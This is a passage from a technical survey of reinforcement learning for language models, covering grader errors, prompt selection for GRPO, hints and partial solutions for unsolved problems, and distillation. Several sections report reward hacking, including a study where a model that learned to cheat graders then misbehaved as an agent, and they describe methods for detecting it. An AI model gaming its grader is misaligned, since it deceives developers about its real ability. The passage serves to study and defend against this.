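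Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the reward hacking and using more varied safety training both worked. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour. This suggests that the other misbehaviour came more from what cheating implied about the model's role than from the cheating itself. The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating was possible, so the study shows what reward hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how often this happens.

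### How to detect it

Testing a grader before training catches crude faults, such as those in the deliberately buggy graders of *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which passed 56% to 87% of wrong answers. These tests can't cover answers that the model doesn't yet write, so a developer also has to check the grader during training.

The most reliable check is to have experts grade a sample of the policy's answers to held-out prompts, without seeing the grader's scores. The sample should include answers that the grader failed as well as ones that it passed, because both are needed to estimate its error rates. The table gives an invented example:

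| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the grader passes | 40% | 70% |
| Passed answers that experts find correct | 75% | 45% |
| Failed answers that experts find correct | 5% | 5% |
| True accuracy | 33% | 33% |
| Share of correct answers passed | 91% | 95% |
| Share of wrong answers passed | 15% | 57% |
| $J$ | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The reward has risen by 30 points, but the model is no better. $J$ is still positive, so training should be working according to the formula for random errors. But $J$ has also halved, which shows that the policy has been moving towards the grader's mistakes. This change is visible only because $J$ was measured at both dates.

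Experts are too expensive to use at every step, so a second grader can score the same answers between expert reviews without contributing to the reward. If the gap between the two graders' scores widens, the model may be exploiting flaws in the training grader. When the training grader runs code tests, the second grader could be a set of tests that training never uses. When the training grader checks only the final answer, the second could be a model that reads the whole response.

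The second grader has to make different mistakes from the first. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judge models made the same errors so often that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. In another study, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that were also overrated by the stronger judge used to evaluate them. A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. When a policy was trained on medical rubrics with a strong judge, other judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

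Somebody should also read the highest-scoring rollouts, since successful exploits score high. If 5% of the passed answers exploit a fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one exploit. At 1%, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. Answers that suddenly become much shorter, longer or more alike are a good place to start, and so are prompts whose pass rate jumps from zero.

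Language models can help with the reading. The same survey describes an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one experiment without knowing which biases the researchers had put into the judge. A detector that read coding agents' attempts did better comparing ten at a time than reading them one by one. It still missed most hacks in which the code looked plausible but did the wrong thing. A person who knows the task has a better chance of catching those. A doctor, for instance, would have noticed the padded answers in OpenAI's medical example immediately.

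## Choosing prompts and keeping scores spread during training

Even a perfect grader gives every rollout the same score if the prompt is far too easy or far too hard for the policy. Before training, a developer can estimate how often this will happen by grading several answers to each prompt and calculating its pass rate.

### The odds of a mixed group

If each of $G$ rollouts passes independently with probability $p$, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the group is mixed:

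$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, $G = 8$ | Rollouts per mixed group, $G = 8$ | Mixed groups, $G = 64$ | Rollouts per mixed group, $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 | nearly 100% | 64 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 | 99.9% | 64 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 | 47% | 135 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 | 6% | about 1,030 |

The formula is symmetric in successes and failures, so a prompt with a 99% pass rate produces mixed groups as rarely as one with a 1% pass rate.

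*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the formula to $Gp$ for small pass rates. A larger group is therefore more likely to be mixed, but it requires proportionally more rollouts, so the number of rollouts per mixed group stays near $1/p$ or above. At a pass rate of 1%, getting one mixed group takes more than 100 rollouts on average, whatever the group size, while eight are enough at a pass rate of 50%.

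Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. The policy always solves 200 of them, solves 300 half the time, 200 one time in ten and 200 one time in a hundred, and never solves the last 100. With groups of eight rollouts per prompt, one pass through the data produces about 427 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures. The other 57% of the rollouts contribute nothing to the reward gradient.

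### Pass rates from small samples

A few rollouts give only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. If a prompt passes four times in eight, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The prompt is still a safe choice, because at any rate in that range, a group of eight rollouts will usually contain both passes and failures.

Unbroken failure is harder to interpret. The table gives the highest pass rate that would still produce nothing but failures at least 5% of the time:

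| Failures in a row | Pass rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |

A developer who estimates a prompt's success rate as 0% after four failures may discard a good prompt. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, use a standard correction that adds half a success and half a failure to the count. Four failures in four attempts then give an estimate of 0.5/5, or 10%, which raises the estimated chance of a mixed group of eight from zero to 57%. Without the correction, their method's accuracy on mathematics fell from 39.5% to 39.1%, which could be due to chance. However, the correction gives the same 10% estimate to prompts that the policy can never solve.

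### Removing prompts before training

The simplest way to use these measurements is to drop every prompt whose trial rollouts all received the same score. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a trial of eight rollouts per prompt would leave about 427. On the next pass, 85% of the groups would have mixed scores, up from 43%.

The filter would also remove prompts that the policy could learn from. Of the 573 it drops, about 86 have a pass rate of 10% and 185 have a pass rate of 1%. A trial of 32 rollouts per prompt would keep nearly all of the 10% prompts but only 55 of the 200 at 1%, and it would use 32,000 rollouts in total instead of 8,000. Losing the 1% prompts matters little at first because they rarely produce mixed groups, but it matters more later if training on easier prompts would have raised their pass rates.

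In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured pass rates far more precisely, with 128 rollouts for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, already succeeded on 82.6% of attempts. It solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Training on all 7,500 raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 40.9%. Training only on the 2,898 problems it solved 120 times or fewer raised the score to 41.7%, which was still a small gain.

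A filter also goes out of date as the policy improves. Prompts that had mixed results come out right on every attempt, and some that the policy used to fail start to get mixed results. A developer can repeat the measurement periodically or select prompts continuously during training.

### Replacing groups that agree

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized continuous selection under the name *dynamic sampling*. The algorithm generates a group of rollouts for each prompt in a batch, discards groups that all passed or all failed, and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

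The discarded groups would have added nothing to the reward gradient, so removing them doesn't change its direction. In an ordinary run, the number of useful groups in each update shrinks as the policy masters more prompts, and the updates become smaller and noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps that number constant but requires more rollouts. DAPO's batches held 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts. If only 46% of groups were mixed, filling such a batch would take about 17,800 rollouts.

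The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any one technique. Because the other techniques were already in place, the experiment doesn't show what dynamic sampling would have achieved alone.

Sources disagree about the effect on training time. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that sampling more outputs adds computation. The DAPO team found that total training time hardly changed, partly because the model needed fewer updates. Also, a few very long answers determine how long each batch takes to generate, so chips that would otherwise sit idle can produce the extra outputs in the meantime. Using idle chips this way doesn't help a developer whose chips are already busy or who pays for each token.

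### Predicting which prompts will be useful

A developer can save rollouts by skipping a prompt before generating anything, but this requires a prediction. Ellison and colleagues compared several approaches on Qwen3-1.7B, using 17,398 mathematics problems and groups of eight:

| Method | Groups generated per update, relative to uniform sampling | Mixed groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1.00 | 45.8% | 37.7% |
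| Skip prompts that a filter predicts to be uninformative | 0.90 | 53.3% | 38.2% |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.48 | 47.1% | 38.5% |
| Aperture | 1.02 | 60.7% | 39.5% |
| Aperture and dynamic sampling | 1.23 | 62.8% | 40.1% |

Aperture, their own method, predicts where each prompt's pass rate is heading. The team first trained a copy of the model briefly on 512 of the problems. It then tried every problem four times with the original model and four times with the copy, which gave an earlier pass rate $p_0$ and a later one $p_1$. A prompt's score is

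$$s = \big[1 - p_1^G - (1-p_1)^G\big] \cdot \big[(1-p_0)^G - (1-p_1)^G\big]$$

or zero if the pass rate fell. The first bracket is the chance of a mixed group at the later pass rate. The second is the drop in the chance that every rollout fails. With groups of eight, a prompt that climbs from 5% to 20% scores 0.412, because it is leaving the region where everything fails. One that climbs from 55% to 92% scores 0.001, although its accuracy improved more, because its groups will soon be all-right. Training then draws high-scoring prompts more often, while a quarter of the sampling stays uniform.

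The table excludes the preparation rollouts, which add 14.7% to the main run's total. All three Aperture runs beat all three uniform runs, so the gain is probably real, though it is less than two percentage points.

The comparison with dynamic sampling is less reliable. When a prompt's scores are all the same, DAPO replaces it with a different prompt, whereas Ellison and colleagues sampled the same prompt up to four more times, which wastes rollouts on prompts that the policy never solves. The reported overhead also seems too low. A prompt that stays unanimous uses five groups and contributes none to training, so if only 47.1% of the generated groups were mixed, the method must have generated at least 1.73 times as many groups as uniform sampling.

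Ellison and colleagues also argue that their score contains information beyond the current pass rate. They divided the problems into thirds by initial pass rate, then split each third in half by Aperture score. In the hardest third, a model trained on the high-scoring half reached 40.1%, compared with 32.8% for the low-scoring half, though both halves started with the same measured pass rate. But they measured that rate with four rollouts per problem, which often can't separate a pass rate of zero from one of 10%. Some of the difference between the halves may therefore have existed from the start and only shown up in the extra rollouts from the briefly trained copy.

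Predictions also become outdated during training. When the team recalculated the scores, their rank correlation with the original scores was 0.84 a quarter of the way through training and 0.61 at the end.

### Dividing rollouts unevenly and enlarging groups

The methods so far give every selected prompt the same number of rollouts. VIP (2026) instead predicts each prompt's pass rate from recent rollouts and divides a fixed budget of rollouts among the prompts to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Elementary sampling theory suggests that if a prompt's noise is proportional to the variance of its reward, the best division gives each prompt rollouts in proportion to the reward's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. With a budget of 24 rollouts, three prompts with pass rates of 50%, 10% and 1% would get about 13, 8 and 3.

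So the least predictable prompt gets the most rollouts, and the hardest gets very few. With three rollouts, the 1% prompt has only a 3% chance of producing a mixed group, down from 8% with an equal division. Xia and colleagues describe other methods that instead use more rollouts on hard questions to catch rare successes. A developer has to choose between the two aims, since rollouts used to reduce noise on medium prompts can't also be used to search for successes on hard ones.

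BroRL (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, avoids the choice by raising the number of rollouts to hundreds for every prompt. The team reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had plateaued after about 3,000 steps of ordinary training started improving again. Large groups find rarer successes and measure each prompt's pass rate more accurately, but they use rollouts inefficiently. In the two-answer model with a pass rate of 1%, going from 8 to 64 rollouts raises GRPO's expected gradient from 0.026 to 0.067, about 2.6 times as much for eight times the rollouts. Spreading the 64 rollouts over eight such prompts would produce a larger total update. Large groups therefore make most sense when a developer has plenty of computing power and few prompts left that the policy hasn't mastered.

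### Learning from groups that agree

Several researchers object to discarding zero-variance groups. GRPO treats a group of eight successes the same as a group of eight failures, even though the grader scored them oppositely. To learn from such a group, an algorithm needs information from outside the group's rewards, and the proposed methods differ in where they get it.

RL-ZVP (ICLR 2026) gives positive advantages to all-right groups and negative ones to all-wrong groups, then adjusts them token by token according to the policy's entropy, which is high where the policy spread its probability over many next tokens. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline that also reuses earlier prompts. The average score on text tasks rose from 25.2 to 29.0 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 47.5 for one with 2 billion. Those gains include any learning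 from groups with both right and wrong answers. The paper also describes LENS, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the policy was in it.

Entropy shows where the policy was uncertain, which may have little to do with where its reasoning was correct. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes this criticism and replaces entropy with a measure of token-level disagreement, which it presents as a better guide to correctness. In a test that used only rollouts from zero-variance groups, its method, CPO, beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This test is more informative than most because the gain could not have come from mixed groups.

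BV-Blend, the method of Chang and colleagues that borrows a baseline from similar prompts, gets its information from rewards at earlier steps. The borrowed figures help only if the algorithm knows how far to trust them. Giving the past and the current group equal weight produced an average score of 43.7, worse than plain GRPO's 45.5. The full method instead sets the weight of the past to

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma}{T\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

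where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of past rewards on similar prompts, $N$ is the effective number of those rewards and $T$ is a setting that controls how quickly trust falls with uncertainty. (The published formula also has a small constant that prevents division by zero.) The memory is short, because with the published settings each update of the record gives 90% of the weight to the latest batch. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when the similar prompts have no variation in their rewards either, as happens when a whole topic is beyond the policy.

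For prompts that the policy nearly always solves, a developer can change how answers are sampled instead of how the advantage is calculated. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature according to each prompt's history, so that the policy gives more varied answers to prompts that have stopped providing a signal. This is more promising for easy prompts, where added randomness can easily spoil an answer that is usually right, than for hard ones like NarrativeQA's, where higher temperatures didn't help.

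Kim and colleagues trained a model to reach the right answer from the beginnings of its own wrong answers. They used the 2,147 problems that the model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. The model tried to finish the answer from each point, and they kept the beginning from which its success rate was closest to 50% for use in training.

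| Training problems | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6% |
| 2,147 nearly solved problems, from the question | 40.7% |
| The same problems, from a faulty beginning | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

With groups of 16, a problem that the model solves 127 times in 128 produces a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, only 12% of the time. If the model instead continues from the beginning of a wrong answer, cut where it still has even odds of success, nearly every group is mixed. This requires finding a rare failure for each problem, which takes many rollouts. Measuring the pass rates took 960,000 rollouts, as many as 28 training passes through the 2,147 problems would use. A developer who needs only one failure per problem could stop sampling as soon as one appears. Choosing where to cut takes more rollouts, but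 cutting every wrong answer in half worked almost as well, at 44.3%.

The trained model became better at recovering from a bad start and slightly worse at following a good one. The method also does not help with the 2,455 problems for which 128 attempts produced no failure.

### Reading a training run

During training, as in a trial run, the average reward can be 0.5 even when no group contains both right and wrong answers. If half the groups are entirely right and half are entirely wrong, the standard deviation of rewards over all rollouts is 0.5, the highest possible, but it is zero within every group. A developer should therefore compute the spread of rewards within each group and then average it across groups.

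Verma recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, with separate figures for all-right and all-wrong groups, because the two call for opposite remedies. Combined with the share of answers that hit the length limit and the score on held-out validation prompts, these figures distinguish most common problems:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
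| Mostly all-wrong groups, many answers cut off | Length limit too low | Raise the limit |
| Mostly all-wrong groups, complete answers that the grader can't read | Faulty answer extraction | Repair the grader or the prompt |
| Mostly all-wrong groups, complete and readable answers | Prompts too hard | Use easier prompts, or supervised fine-tuning first |
| Mostly all-right groups | Prompts too easy | Add harder prompts, or stop if validation has levelled off too |
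| Many mixed groups, validation rising | Training works | Continue |
| Many mixed groups, reward rising, validation falling | Reward hacking or overfitting | Stop and read the rollouts |

Three of Verma's runs had long stretches of zero reward, and the reward alone did not show why. In the first, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task, and an easier starting task fixed it. In the second, the Countdown run with a limit of 256 tokens, every answer was cut off before it could earn anything. The all-wrong share was 100% in both runs, so only the share of cut-off answers distinguished a task the model could not do from a token limit that takes a minute to change.

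The third run was healthy, although about 70% of its steps had a reward of zero and a loss of exactly zero. It was training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with right-or-wrong rewards and eight attempts per prompt. Verma had already drafted the order to stop it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps, where the average reward was 0.48. The batches were probably tiny, perhaps a single prompt each, because in a large batch where nearly every prompt failed, a few successes would have raised the step's average only slightly above zero. Averaged over all steps, the reward was about 0.14, which is normal for hard problems. A developer with small batches should therefore average over many steps before judging a run.

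Cut-off answers also harm runs that are otherwise working. If the grader fails every answer that reaches the token limit, training discourages sound reasoning that was only too long. The DAPO team left these answers out of the update, and the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. The team later added a penalty that grew over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 permitted tokens, to discourage rambling without treating long answers as wrong, and the score rose from 38% to 41%.

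Falling variety among the answers is another warning sign. In the team's early runs, the policy's entropy dropped quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical, which leads to identical scores even on a suitable prompt. The team raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. This added two points on AIME.

A validation set needs enough questions to give a reliable score. Verma calculates that when accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points for 36 questions and 4.4 for 500. One version of a search agent scored 66.7% on roughly 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. Validation accuracy can also rise slowly at first. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters scored 1.2% before training, 5.0% after ten steps and 29.7% after twenty. Stopping at the tenth step because accuracy was still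 below 10% would have missed the improvement.

### Mixed scores without better results

*DAPO* found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, even with a reliable checker. The share of mixed groups is also often a poor predictor of accuracy. In *Prompt replay* (2026), reusing prompts with well-mixed scores alongside new ones sharply reduced the number of zero-variance prompts and increased the average size of the advantages. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run, but it then levelled off, and the baseline caught up.

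A higher share of mixed groups can even come with slightly lower accuracy. When Ellison and colleagues removed the uniform part of Aperture's sampling, the share of mixed groups rose from 60.7% to 63.1%, while accuracy fell from 39.5% to 38.9%. On logic puzzles, the share rose from 52.1% to 54.9% and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 18.0%. Without the uniform part, Aperture undersampled prompts that were already mixed and stayed that way, because its score is higher for prompts that are about to become mixed.

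Kim and colleagues' results provide a clearer case. The 2,898 MATH problems that their model had not mastered had an average pass rate of about 57%, calculated from the published figures. Training on them raised the average test score by 1.1 points. Training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty, which came from a harder collection and had pass rates close to 50%, raised it by 3.4 points. The model may have almost never solved some of the MATH problems, but their pass rates can't all have been at the extremes, and many must have given mixed groups.

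A mixed group shows only that some answers passed and others failed. The difference may come from a lucky guess, a grading error, an arithmetic slip with no general lesson, or a method that would also work on new problems. All of these produce the same advantages, so to tell them apart, a developer has to train for a while on a sample of the prompts and test the model on problems it has not seen.

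## Training on problems the model never solves

One run earned no reward in 156 steps, which Verma attributes to a task far too hard for the model and the lack of easier versions to start from. There was as much reason to stop at the fifth step as at the 156th, so Verma now sets a rule before launch to change the task if a trial batch contains no success.

Developers can't always follow that advice, because the problems a model never solves are often the ones they most want it to learn. Such problems are also common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. Researchers have tried several ways to make these problems learnable, for instance by showing the model part of a solution.

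### Never, or almost never

After $n$ failures in a row, a problem's pass rate $p$ is probably below about $3/n$, the value at which $(1-p)^n$ drops to 5%. After 1,000 failures this bound is 0.3%, but no number of failures proves that the pass rate is zero.

In practice, the training budget determines which problems count as unsolvable. Ten passes through the data with groups of eight give each problem 80 attempts. If the policy didn't improve in the meantime, a problem with a 1% pass rate would have a 55% chance of at least one success. A problem with a 0.1% pass rate would have only an 8% chance, so the run would probably learn nothing from it, although a larger run could.

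*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem "N-unsolvable" if $N$ attempts all fail. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. Any one of these could have a pass rate as high as 4.6%, but most never produced a useful signal during training.

Choosing problems because the model failed them makes the set look harder than it is. Qu and colleagues kept only problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts, each with up to 32,000 tokens. When they retested the model on these problems, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts. At that rate, 128 attempts produce 0.7 successes on average, so failing all of them is not unusual. Many of the problems were therefore very hard for the model but not impossible.

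Even occasional success on a problem may not be enough for a model to learn it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that models failed to learn a substantial share of hard examples even when some rollouts were correct. The gradients from these examples had little in common with those from other examples, and existing optimisation and sampling techniques didn't help.

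### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues first tried to make the policy explore more. An entropy bonus made its choices increasingly random until training broke down. Raising the upper clipping limit, as the DAPO team had done, also increased the randomness. Neither change made the policy solve noticeably more problems than plain GRPO did. The team then rewarded a set of $k$ attempts if any of them succeeded, instead of rewarding each attempt separately. A set still received no reward when every attempt failed, and results got worse as $k$ grew.

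POPE attaches the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and tells the model to continue from there. It uses the shortest opening from which the original model succeeds at least once. Half the hard prompts include this opening and half contain only the problem. The model learns only from the text it writes, so training never makes it imitate the human solution.

The table shows results when the model gets no help at test time. The hard problems are the 256 it trained on, and HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

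| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

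Plain training on the hard problems raised success from 0.6% to 13.6%, so some of the pass rates must have been above zero. POPE improved on plain training by only two points on single attempts, but by almost ten with 16 attempts. It helped far more when the training data also contained easy problems, because adding them nearly eliminated plain training's gains on the hard ones.

Qu and colleagues call this *ray interference*. Training improves the policy fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, and these changes hinder its progress on other problems. The easy problems had pass rates of about 30%. In the two-answer model, the gradient at that pass rate is about 37 times as large as at 0.57%, so the easy problems largely determine how the shared weights change.

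The team attributes the carryover to the bare problems to guided attempts teaching the model to finish from a promising position. Reasoning models often rework earlier steps, so guided attempts also give them practice from positions closer to the start. Without guidance, the model then only has to reach one of these positions. To test this, the team told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It solved more of the guided problems and fewer of the bare ones, as expected if the explanation is right.

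A hint can be less specific than the opening of a solution. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds hints only to problems that the model failed on every attempt in the current group. The most effective hints named the knowledge the problem required without giving the answer or any detailed steps. The model's own hints worked, but hints from a stronger model worked better. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), adding a simpler subproblem to the prompt let a model solve, at least once, 78 of 98 problems that it had never solved before.

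Success with a hint is useful only if the policy later succeeds without it. Xia and colleagues train a second model, the hinter, to write hints that help the policy do this. When every attempt in a group fails, the hinter reads the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes several candidate hints. The policy then makes a new group of attempts with each hint. With four hints and groups of eight, this adds 32 rollouts per failed question.

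The hinter earns more for a hint that produces a mixed group, and less if the correct attempts depend heavily on the hint. Xia and colleagues measure this dependence, which they call *hint reliance*, by comparing how probable a correct attempt $\tau$ is with and without the hint $h$:

$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the policy might have thought of anyway, so its reliance is low. A hint that states the factors does the work for the policy, and its reliance is high. If $p_h$ is the pass rate with the hint and $\rho_c$ the average reliance of correct attempts, the pass rate without the hint satisfies

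$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

If a model passes 50% of the time with a hint, its pass rate without the hint is at least 6.8% when the reliance is 2, but this lower bound falls to 0.02% when the reliance is 8.

This guarantee applies to the policy before the update, and it also limits how much a hint with low reliance can raise the pass rate. If the unaided pass rate is 0.1%, any hint that raises it to 50% must have a reliance of at least 6.2. As the unaided pass rate approaches zero, the minimum reliance grows without limit, so for a problem the policy never solves, no effective hint can have low reliance. The method therefore suits problems that the policy solves only rarely. Xia and colleagues report that it beat both GRPO and earlier hint methods on the two models they trained, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters.

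### More attempts, or longer ones

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Never Give Up in September 2026. The method gives a problem more attempts when every attempt in a group has failed, and it needs no solution or hint. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a failed group has a 50% chance of receiving eight new attempts that start from the original question.

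At a pass rate of 1%, the extra attempts raise the chance of finding a success from 7.7% to 11.3% and the average number of rollouts from 8 to 11.7. The number of rollouts per success hardly changes, so the benefit comes from moving rollouts towards hard problems. If the pass rate is zero, the extra attempts produce no successes.

Sarch and colleagues argue that a new attempt should make use of the failed one. Their models answer questions about tiny details in large images, such as the text on a distant sign, and can zoom in on parts of the image. Most failures happened because the model gave up or answered too early. When an answer is wrong during training, their method deletes it along with the reasoning just before it, but keeps the record of where the model has looked. It then inserts a sentence saying that the evidence isn't decisive yet and forces the model to zoom in again.

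The model recovered from between 18% and 29% of failed attempts this way. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 38% to 23%. After training, the versions of this model scored as follows on the hard part of the VisualProbe test:

| Training | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| Never Give Up | 59.4% |
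| Continuing after failure | 66.0% |

Judging by the percentages, the test has 106 hard questions, so the lead over Never Give Up is seven questions. On medium-difficulty questions, Never Give Up was slightly ahead, at 67.9% against 67.5%.

The new method also trains the model to recognise its own wrong answers, because at test time there is no grader to make it try again. Without that training, the model scored 64.2% on the hard questions, so most of the method's lead must have come from something else. At test time, forcing the model from standard training to keep looking raised its accuracy only to 52.8%.

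### Scoring the steps of wrong answers

Among eight wrong answers, some may contain better reasoning than others. A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses these scores only when every final answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, the reward comes only from the ordinary checker.

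VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same attempt. It then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that two wrong attempts have three steps each:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First attempt, credit | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| First attempt, advantage | +1.77 | +0.38 | −0.85 |
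| Second attempt, score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second attempt, credit | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second attempt, advantage | +0.54 | −0.85 | −1.00 |

Both attempts open with an equally good step, but the first attempt's opening step receives more reward because a good second step follows it. The update reinforces that second step and discourages the error at the end.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, training on a single reward for the whole answer that combined the step scores. The step scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat, which is reward hacking. They prove that VeriGate resists one form of reward hacking. If the policy finds a style that raises every step's credit by the same amount or factor, the advantages don't change. However, the proof doesn't cover a policy that writes more steps. Because the credits are sums, an attempt can earn more credit for its early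 steps by splitting the same reasoning into smaller pieces.

Step scores are also least reliable on the problems where VeriGate uses them. On MATH-500, the process reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well, but on harder sets many correct solutions scored low. The paper reports average accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on GSM8K and MATH, which are fairly easy. The larger model initially received no reward on 41.7% of MATH prompts and 79.2% of prompts from the harder DAPO collection.

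### Writing an answer jointly with a teacher

*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents PICO, a method that constructs a correct answer the policy could plausibly have written itself. When all eight rollouts fail, the policy writes one more answer, token by token, together with a teacher model that can read an expert's solution. At each point, the method considers only tokens that rank high with both models and picks one according to the policy's probabilities.

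Suppose the student has a 50% probability of writing "expand" next, 30% for "factor" and 15% for "substitute". The teacher is given the solution, which factors the expression, so it ranks "factor" first, "substitute" second and "expand" third. If the method must keep at least 40% of the student's probability, the teacher's first choice is not enough at 30%, so the method also allows the second, for a total of 45%. The student then chooses "factor" two thirds of the time and "substitute" one third, because the two keep their original 2:1 ratio.

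If the checker accepts the joint answer, it replaces one of the failed rollouts. Wang and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so this answer gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. Joint writing produced a correct answer for up to 80% of groups in which every rollout had failed. The researchers report that PICO outperformed GRPO and several other ways of using expert solutions.

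The minimum share of the student's probability applies to each token separately, so small departures can add up to a long answer that the student would almost never write on its own. The gains may also come partly from the teacher's earlier training. In the mathematics experiments, the teacher had already learned to follow instructions and solve problems, while the students had only been pretrained.

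### Demonstrations, easier problems and distillation

A model can learn by imitating good answers even when all its own attempts fail. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations overcame the failure on NarrativeQA in Razin and colleagues' experiments, but it can also hurt performance. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on full human solutions to the hard problems, its success rate on them rose from 0.6% to only 2.0%, compared with 13.6% from reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are short and polished, whereas the model had learned to reason at length and correct itself, so imitating them disrupted a method that worked.

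Demonstrations from another language model can be a better match. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task in which a model must find a path through a graph and initially never succeeds. In a post about the work, they write that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts helped because reinforcement learning then had successes to build on.

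They also compared several remedies that need no demonstrations. Rewards for partial progress and incentives for variety failed when the model never produced a correct answer. When they added easier versions of the task to the training data, the model eventually solved the original version with no change to the algorithm.

This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, who found that easy problems hindered learning. The results probably differ because a smaller graph requires the same kind of search as a larger one, whereas an arbitrary easy mathematics problem may be unrelated to a hard one. Qu and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on two problems, one easy and one hard. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, and an unrelated one slowed it badly.

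*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a simulation where each hard problem contains four difficult decisions and the easy problems contain none. After three passes through the data, GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A method that also used worked solutions as guidance reached 99.5% on the hard problems, accepting an average of 7.4 guided answers per run. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across problems.

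Distillation trains a student to match a stronger model. In the on-policy version that Verma describes, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point. Training then reduces the gap

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

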